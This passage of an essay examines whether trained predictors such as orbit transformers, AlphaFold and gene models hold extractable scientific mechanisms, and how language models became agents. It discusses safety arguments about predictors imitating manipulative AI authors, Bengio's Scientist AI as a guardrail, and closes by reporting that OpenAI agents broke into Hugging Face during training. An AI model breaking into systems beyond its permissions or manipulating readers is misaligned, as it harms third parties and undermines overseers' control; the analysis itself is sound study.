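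P(*ŷ*ᵢ = *ŷ*ⱼ | same position) and 1 − P(*ŷ*ᵢ = *ŷ*ⱼ | different positions)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 means the network's answers carry no information about position and 1 is perfect. They ran the same test on the board game Othello, where two lists of moves count as the same if they lead to the same board. The table compares networks trained to predict moves with untrained ones. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

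| | Same state, untrained | Same state, trained | Different states, untrained | Different states, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five positions, transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Five positions, LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |

If the scale rises linearly from chance, the transformer's score of 0.483 means it gave two lists with the same endpoint the same label about 74% of the time. Yet the move it rated most likely was always legal. This check is lenient for the counter, because staying put is always a legal move. It is stricter for Othello, where the transformer's preferred move was still legal 99.9% of the time.

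The networks seem to generalise partly according to which moves are legal. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, and the networks tended to treat them alike. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct Othello boards, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one.

For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity calculated from this state. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

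### A different law for every sample

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the transformer had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force on a planet, then used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions.

Symbolic regression searches through formulas built from variables, constants and simple operations, and looks for one that is accurate and short. Suppose the force is 1.00, 0.25 and 0.11 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The formula 1/*r* gives 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33, which is a poor fit. The formula 1/*r*² needs one more operation but fits almost exactly. Adding a sine term might match the rounding errors too, but it would make the formula longer for very little gain in accuracy. Software for symbolic regression therefore scores each formula by how much accuracy it adds for its extra complexity.

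The researchers did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

As a control, they applied the same procedure to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the search itself could find the law.

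The control had an advantage, however, because it received the masses. A heavy planet and a light one can follow nearly the same orbit, so the positions contain very little information about a planet's own mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In a separate test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The law from that transformer was *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

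The missing masses therefore don't fully explain the failure. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

### How a graph network gave up Newton's law

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law of gravity from a neural network trained on real data. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA records at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of these records and kept another three for validation.

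Their network was a graph network, which represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network turns the displacement between the bodies into an interaction vector **e**ᵢⱼ. Each body also has one adjustable number, *v*ᵢ. The predicted acceleration of body *i* is

**a**ᵢ = (Σⱼ **e**ᵢⱼ) / *v*ᵢ

Training adjusts the small network and the 31 numbers together until the accelerations match the data. Since force equals mass times acceleration, **e**ᵢⱼ corresponds to a force and *v*ᵢ to a mass.

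The researchers then applied symbolic regression to the small network alone. Newton's law scored best out of more than a hundred million candidate formulas. The numbers *v*ᵢ differed from the true masses, relative to the sun's, by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from.

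By the grades used for the orchard, this is a full explanation, because anyone with the formula and the masses can discard the network. It is also a rediscovery. It depended on a good deal of physics that the researchers had built in:

| Assumption | How they built it in |
|---|---|
| Bodies act on one another in pairs | One interaction for each pair |
| Newton's second law | Acceleration is the total interaction divided by one number per body |
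| Newton's third law | The interactions on the two bodies in a pair are equal and opposite |
| Location in space makes no difference | The network receives only relative positions |
| Direction in space makes no difference | The researchers rotated the data at random during training |

The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, and how large the masses are. Lemos and colleagues write that nobody can discover a theory without some such assumptions, and they describe their method as a tool to help scientists.

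This success doesn't carry over to a model trained only to predict, because such a model has no part designed to compute a force. Lemos and colleagues knew before they began which part to examine and what its output meant. They also trained on accelerations, which are one step from forces, while Vafa's transformer received only positions, at intervals of a week or six months. Someone examining that transformer's 109 million parameters would have no indication of which ones, if any, had to do with gravity.

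Within its limits, the method does show that neural networks can help extract knowledge. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), an earlier paper on the same technique, argues that searching for formulas directly in the raw data would have been intractable for the problems it considers. The network first breaks the problem into pieces small enough to search. The method could therefore help in a field where scientists know the general framework but not the particular law.

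The data also limit what anyone can extract. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and the small moons hardly pull on anything else, so the masses of these bodies have little effect on how other bodies move. Mass estimates for such bodies tended to be the worst.

### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Vafa's transformer had failed and how little physics would be enough to fix it. One problem was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a bin's true coordinate from the network's representation of that bin had an *R*² of only 0.86. With positions represented this inaccurately, the network would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

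Liu and colleagues therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws require only the last two, which are enough to estimate a planet's position and velocity. They then trained linear probes to predict the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations.

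| Past positions available | Force, *R*² | Ellipse, *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network sees 100 past positions, it apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done. When it sees only two, it has too little history to average out errors, and it represents the gravitational force precisely.

This makes it less likely that Vafa's result reflects a general inability of transformers to represent forces. But the setup was easier, because every orbit had the same sun and there were no masses to infer. Liu and colleagues also relied on their knowledge of Newton's mechanics in choosing two positions, and they acknowledge that they could find the force with probes only because they knew to look for it.

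The networks with long histories also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A team that wanted the best predictor would therefore have chosen a network that represented forces less precisely. They might still have learned something valuable from it. An astronomer in 1600 who extracted ellipses from a network would have made one of the great discoveries of the age, but would not have found Newton's law of gravity.

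### Genes that rise together

Biologists face a similar problem, but they don't know the answer in advance. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. Researchers hoped to learn which genes control which others by examining the models' attention, the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each gene's representation draws on every other gene's.

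The activity of two genes can be correlated without either gene controlling the other. Suppose genes A and B both become active when a cell divides. A model can use A to predict B, but a drug that switched A off would leave B unchanged, because cell division drives them both.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared Geneformer's attention with experiments in which biologists turned genes down one at a time and recorded which others changed. As with the blood test, an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Attention scored 0.704 at identifying the genes that changed, and a plain correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703. A gene's variance contains no information about which gene the biologists turned down, but it scored 0.881, evidently because some genes respond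 to almost anything.

Three simple statistics for each gene together reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered that by 0.0004. In a second type of cell, attention was clearly better than correlation, but it again added practically nothing to the simple statistics. Kendiukhov also disabled the 50 of 324 attention components that best matched known gene regulation and found no significant loss. Disabling 20 random components did slightly more harm.

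These tests had no positive control comparable to the one for orbits. Kendiukhov acknowledges that no known method recovers causal links between genes at this scale, so the tests might miss such links even in a model that represented them. The tests also examined only particular components, so the information could be elsewhere in the network.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the activations that pass from layer to layer instead. It reports that between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biology. But the authors also tested 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of genes. The features responded in a way specific to the genes that a factor controls for only three of the 48 (6.2%). The authors attribute this low rate to the models rather than the tools.

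Both papers suggest training a model on experiments in which biologists have changed a gene's activity. This would let the model learn from interventions without becoming an agent.

### The model and the world

In *From Observation to Insight* (July 2026), Posner, Lei and Schölkopf draw a general conclusion from these cases. They write that "interpretability research is about interpreting the model, not the world," and that no tool can extract a mechanism the model has not learned.

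Posner and colleagues begin by distinguishing description from explanation. Given the sun's angle, one can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow or the shadow's length from the height, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. They hold that good explanations account for many observations with a few mechanisms that apply in many settings. Ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions, and a network can predict accurately in many ways that don't involve such mechanisms. They conclude that researchers can't count on finding explanatory structure after training and have to encourage it during training.

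They propose models built from a library of reusable mechanisms. Training would minimise the sum of three terms:

complexity of the parts + failure to reuse them + prediction error

For example, a model of several solar systems would do better applying one rule of attraction to all of them than a separate rule to each. Posner and colleagues say that no existing system does all of this, although many have some of the ingredients. Lemos's graph network illustrates the idea on a small scale, since it applied one force calculation to all 465 pairs.

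The first half of the argument, that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network contains a mechanism, is well supported. The protein models' errors also suggest this, since the models place ATP in binding sites that should no longer hold it. The evidence that mechanisms are usually absent is weaker. Posner and colleagues cite the orbit study as showing that models fail to internalise Newton's mechanics. But Vafa and colleagues tested what their network did after fine-tuning, and a network can contain information it doesn't use on a new task.

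Two of Vafa's own results show this. The Othello transformer scored no better on the inductive bias probe than an untrained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on a larger set of games to predict which player had more pieces, the Othello transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so the former must have learned a good deal about the board. The researchers also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training text.

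The test also requires researchers to name the theory they are looking for, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. A network that had learned Kepler's ellipses perfectly could fail a test for Newton's mechanics.

More training might change the result, but more of the same data probably wouldn't be enough. When Liu and colleagues kept the 7,000 bins and increased the training data, the network's map of space improved more and more slowly, and enlarging its internal representation of each bin hardly helped. More varied data seem more promising, because a network that also had to predict tides, comets and falling stones would benefit more from a common law than one that only continues orbits, which it can do with ellipses. Posner and colleagues leave open whether scale alone could eventually produce explanatory structure.

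The knot theorem and the Alzheimer's hypothesis show that people can also learn from predictors that may contain no mechanism. Posner and colleagues' argument therefore applies more to extracting a finished explanation than to getting a useful lead.

In 2020, Hubinger assumed that a predictor good enough to be competitive would have useful internal representations, which left extraction as the main uncertainty. That assumption still looks reasonable if "useful" includes ellipses and groups of genes that are active together, but much less safe if people need to know what would happen when they intervene, as they do when designing a drug. A team may then have to build some theory into its model, collect experimental data or accept less accurate predictions, any of which could reduce its lead before extraction begins.

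## Language models: predictors that were turned into agents

Hubinger wrote in 2020 that powerful predictors would probably be competitive to train, and gave GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, as his example. He was right about training, but OpenAI and its rivals turned GPT-2's successors into agents. Language models are therefore the best record so far of what developers do with a strong general predictor.

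### From the next word to the next action

GPT-2 learned from web pages to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, training minimises

−Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The training text already exists, so the network's outputs during training can't change what comes next. As with AlphaFold, training can't favour an output for its effect on people.

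A pure next-word predictor is awkward to use. Someone who types a question may get five more questions back, because on the web questions often come in lists. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on examples of helpful answers and then on people's ratings of the models' outputs. The second step used reinforcement learning, in which a network's outputs are scored and it becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained the same way. ChatGPT was still mostly a tool, since it returned an answer and a person decided what to do with it.

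From about 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to tasks with checkable results, such as programs that have to pass a set of tests. This kind of training maximises the expected score

E[*R*(*y*)]

where *y* is the whole sequence of outputs that the model produces and *R* is the score for the result. The model now learns from its own attempts instead of from text that people wrote, and training favours outputs for what they bring about.

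A simple loop turns those outputs into actions. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. Software gives the model her request and a list of commands it can use. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the software runs it and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model may then edit the file, run the tests, read the error message and edit again, for hundreds of steps without human approval. Each step is still a calculation of likely next tokens, but the loop as a whole chooses actions to bring about a result, which makes it an agent.

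METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task such agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. METR's revised test, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable. A correction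 in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects a trend this steep.

Models also grew much larger and learned from more text over the same period, so these figures don't isolate what reinforcement learning or the loop contributed.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026). The Business Times reported a figure above $40 billion in August 2026. These totals don't separate agents from chat, so their growth doesn't prove that customers prefer agents. One ChatGPT subscription can cover both, and software companies pay by the token whether the model answers a question or runs for an hour. Agents use far more tokens, so they raise revenue even when the customer gains little.

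The $6 billion gives a rough idea of what a tool can earn, because in 2024 few customers had agents that could work for long without help. Agents can account for at most the growth since then, and some of that surely came from better answers and more subscribers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

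This supports Branwen's forecast that there would always be pressure to turn tools into agents. It is weaker evidence that agents have proved more valuable than tools to the companies that buy them. No company had a microscope AI to sell, so buyers never chose between microscopes and agents.

### Protein predictors as an agent's tools

The turn to agents has not made predictors obsolete in science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes predictive models such as AlphaFold from agentic systems, which break a goal into steps, call other programs, inspect the results and change their plans. Because people give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success, King concludes that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy". An executive quoted by Fortune (2026) on Anthropic's partnerships with biology institutes made a similar contrast, calling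 AlphaFold's achievement incredible but describing the new aim as embedding AI in the daily work of scientific teams.

The Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Wu and colleagues presented in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), puts a version of AlphaFold inside such a system. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and the aim was to find some that bind newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The work went roughly as follows:

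1. A human researcher sets the goal. A language model with the role of principal investigator proposes a team, and the same model plays the other parts under different prompts, such as immunologist, computational biologist and critic.
2. The agents add text in turn to a shared discussion. They settle on modifying four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing, and choose three programs for the job.
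3. ESM, a protein language model, scores possible changes to single amino acids. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the promising candidates fit against the virus's spike protein, and Rosetta, an older physics-based program, estimates how strongly they bind.
4. A weighted sum of the three scores determines which candidates go forward for another change.
5. People make the finalists in a laboratory and measure what they bind.

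This produced 92 designs, two of which bound a recent variant, JN.1 or KP.3, better than before while still binding the original virus strongly.

AlphaFold-Multimer did much the same job here as AlphaFold 2 did for the biologist studying the wheat fungus, and neither model took any actions. The agents made the decisions that the biologist had made herself, such as which proteins to start from and which predictions to pursue. A non-agentic predictor can therefore be part of a fairly agentic system, although a person still guided the discussions in this case.

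Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a later campaign in which people did much less. The task was to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target. Staff wrote a prompt of about 30,000 tokens and gave Claude internet access, papers on protein design, and graphics processors for running publicly available design and co-folding models. After that they gave no scientific guidance, but they approved requests such as network access, kept the machines running, and ordered the finished designs. Claude picked the site on each target, generated candidates with the design models, used the co-folding models to predict whether the candidates would bind, and refined them over several rounds.

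Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

| Setup | Limit on time and computing | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours | 26.7% |
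| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 24 hours, 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |
| Typical campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | Varies | 10% to 15% |

Human protein designers already use the same specialist models, so this comes close to comparing people with a predictor to an agent with a predictor, which AlphaFold's record didn't allow. The comparison isn't controlled, because Anthropic took the typical rate from a public collection of designs whose makers had other targets and budgets. The larger computing limit equals about 260 graphics processors running for two days, which many laboratories could not afford. On RBX1, a target from one of Adaptyv's competitions, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entrants', and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner. That comparison is fairer because the target was the same, though the average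 entrant may not be a leading expert. Anthropic sells the product it was testing, but outside laboratories took the measurements and Anthropic has published the data.

The agent did poorly on some targets. None of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind. For BBF-14, a barrel-shaped protein that does not occur in nature, only three worked. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill had found that co-folding models rely on resemblance to familiar proteins, so the predictors may have been unreliable for these targets, but both targets may also just be hard.

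The agent saved a large share of the design time but a smaller share of the whole project's time. Anthropic says experts usually need days or weeks to operate these models, and laboratory tests still take weeks. Suppose design takes three weeks and testing takes six. An agent that finishes the design in two days cuts the total from 63 days to 44, making the project about 1.4 times faster. Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to argue against human overseers, also limits agents when the slow step is an experiment.

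The agents used the predictors' answers, as biologists do, and the end result was a list of proteins. Nobody in either project read a network's internals.

### Hundreds of proofs and a disputed enzyme

Agents have produced knowledge much faster in mathematics, where claims can be tested without a laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The model's training began on 28 August, less than six weeks before the release, according to OpenAI's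 *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

This knowledge is in writing, so a mathematician can learn what the model found by reading a paper, whereas the team behind the knot theorem had to work out what a network's sensitivities meant. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to solve ten earlier problems at roughly $2,000 in total. Extracting knowledge from a network would have to be very cheap to compete with that, and Hubinger left open how much work it would take.

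The comparison leaves out the work of checking and understanding the papers. Only about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version.

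Even a correct proof may teach people little. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* calls such papers almost impenetrable to people. It also reports that OpenAI claimed on 26 October to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

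A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two. If so, mathematicians could be confident that the theorem is true while studying an argument that no computer has verified. Whether the proof matches the code is similar to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's question of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, although here both the proof and the code are outputs.

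So agents reduce the need for knowledge extraction without removing it. For part of the work, people now study manuscripts written by agents instead of activations, which at least gives them sentences and equations to start from. AlphaFold and GraphCast can't write papers, so if they contain something that nobody knows, people will have to get it from their internals or from experiments on their outputs.

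The manuscripts also don't clearly support the case for agents over tools. In *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Dent (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The agent may reason for hours, but someone who gives it a problem and receives a proof is using it much as they would use an oracle. Much of this resembles what Hubinger calls STEM AI. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also thought of some of the problems, which would be a larger step.

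#### Who found the repeating pattern

Anthropic's enzyme discovery came from a more open-ended search. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how biologists at the company asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the task, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement shares features with CRISPR, the bacterial system from which biologists made their best-known gene-editing tools.

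Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its work, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Claude was trained on this material. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

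Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims credit only for noticing the repeats and what they suggest. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed paper has appeared. Like the Alzheimer's blood test, it is a promising hypothesis, and if Mestre is right, it wasn't new to everyone. Anthropic estimates that such a search would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, so the agents saved a good deal of time. But they found the pattern in a database of gene sequences, so the episode is no evidence of what people could read out of Claude.

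### When predicting an action means planning one

Developers chose to turn language models into agents. That choice doesn't show whether a general predictor would have stayed non-agentic without it.

Hubinger doubted in 2020 that one could draw a clean line between modelling the world and optimising. His problem cases were questions that a good world model ought to be able to answer, such as what the best action would be for some agent in a given situation. If *x* is the situation, *s* a possible outcome and *u*(*s*) its value to the agent, the answer is the action *a* that maximises

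Σ P(*s* | *x*, *a*) *u*(*s*)

with the sum taken over all outcomes. The probabilities are ordinary predictions. Finding the best *a* requires a search, or something that does the work of one.

Suppose an emergency manager gives a model 40 evacuation routes and asks which would get the most people away from a hurricane. The model can predict the result of each route, and she can compare them. If she instead asks what an expert planner would do, without listing any options, the model has to come up with plans and judge them to answer well, even though it is only predicting what a person would say. Hubinger concluded that a "pure world model" would have to exclude such questions, estimate the answers without optimising, or make them safe in some other way.

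Researchers have found signs of this kind of planning. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, without its tree search. In positions where the network found a single best line, a probe recovered the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The network had learned partly by predicting which moves a search would choose, and looking ahead evidently improved those predictions. Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word, the model usually wrote a line that led to a different one.

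Neither network needed a goal beyond the next moves or the next line of verse, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond prediction. But Hubinger's rule of halting on any optimisation, which might have stopped AlphaFold, might also exclude both networks and most other predictors good enough to be interesting. A more useful rule would have to distinguish planning a rhyme from planning to influence the reader, even though both involve representing a future result and working towards it.

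He also cited a more speculative argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that a nearly perfect predictor might give weight to hypotheses that contain agents. Those agents could predict accurately until they had a chance to influence people with a false answer. The argument depends on a theoretical limit that no computer can reach, and Hubinger left open whether anything similar would happen in practice.

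### Predicting the wrong author

Hubinger returned to the subject with Jermyn, Treutlein and other colleagues in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They supposed that a language model is a predictor of what text would appear in the world, and asked how people could use it safely. The user describes a situation, and the model predicts what someone in that situation would write. A well-chosen description might yield a useful research paper without anyone building an agent.

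The danger is that the likeliest author may be an AI. Suppose that one paper in a hundred has an AI author, but that AI authors are a thousand times as likely as people to produce a paper as good as the one requested. The odds that an AI wrote it are then

(1 / 99) × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

A faithful predictor would imitate that AI, including any attempt to manipulate its readers. The text could then serve that AI's goals even though the model had none of its own. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest using descriptions that make a human author more likely, and keeping requests modest, because a human author becomes less likely as the quality of the requested work rises. OpenAI's manuscripts make this harder than it was in 2023, because a predictor trained on text from late 2026 would reasonably predict that an AI wrote a proof of a famous open problem.

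Predictions can also change what they describe. If a trusted model predicts a run on a bank, depositors may withdraw their money and make it true. A prediction of calm would also have come true. Since both predictions would be accurate, some other property of the model determines which one it makes. AlphaFold didn't have this problem, because a protein's shape doesn't depend on predictions about it.

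### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build a general predictor that avoids these difficulties by design. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI. It has two parts, a world model that proposes theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Instead of committing to one theory *T*, it averages over many:

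P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, *T*) P(*T* | data)

For the growers who noticed smaller harvests after warm July nights, one theory, with a probability of 0.3, is that the heat harms the trees. The other, with a probability of 0.7, is that warm valleys merely have poor soil. If cooling the trees would help with a probability of 0.9 on the first theory and 0.1 on the second, the system should give a 0.34 probability that cooling would help. Unlike a next-word predictor, the system is meant to estimate what is true instead of what people would write, which is supposed to keep it from imitating a human or artificial author. Its theories would be explicit, so people would also have less need to extract them. The system is closer to the explanatory models that Posner and colleagues call for than to microscope AI.

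Bengio and colleagues see three uses for it: to help human scientists, to act as a guardrail for agents, and to study how to build more powerful AI safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if the estimate were too high.

One objection is that anyone could convert a Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat, much as the coding loop does with a language model. Whether the system is an agent would then depend on who controls it as well as how it works. A second objection is that science involves choosing actions. King uses almost the same name, "AI Scientist", for the opposite idea, a system that designs experiments, carries them out and revises its hypotheses. His example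 is Adam, a robot that did this with yeast in the 2000s and made new discoveries. A Scientist AI could rank possible experiments by how much people could expect to learn from each, and leave people to run them, but Branwen's argument from speed applies to every round of experiments.

Averaging over theories is also much harder to do than to write down, because there are far too many theories to list. A real system would need a neural network to approximate the average, and people would again have to work out what that network had learned.

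Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million in initial funding, far less than the revenues of companies that sell agents. No published test seems to have compared a Scientist AI with a leading agent, so the case for it still depends mostly on its design. Its most likely use may be as a guardrail, because agent developers need one and could use it without giving up agents.

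In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported pausing some higher-risk training environments for several weeks after incidents of its own. Such delays are a drawback of agency that comparisons of hit rates or task lengths leave out.
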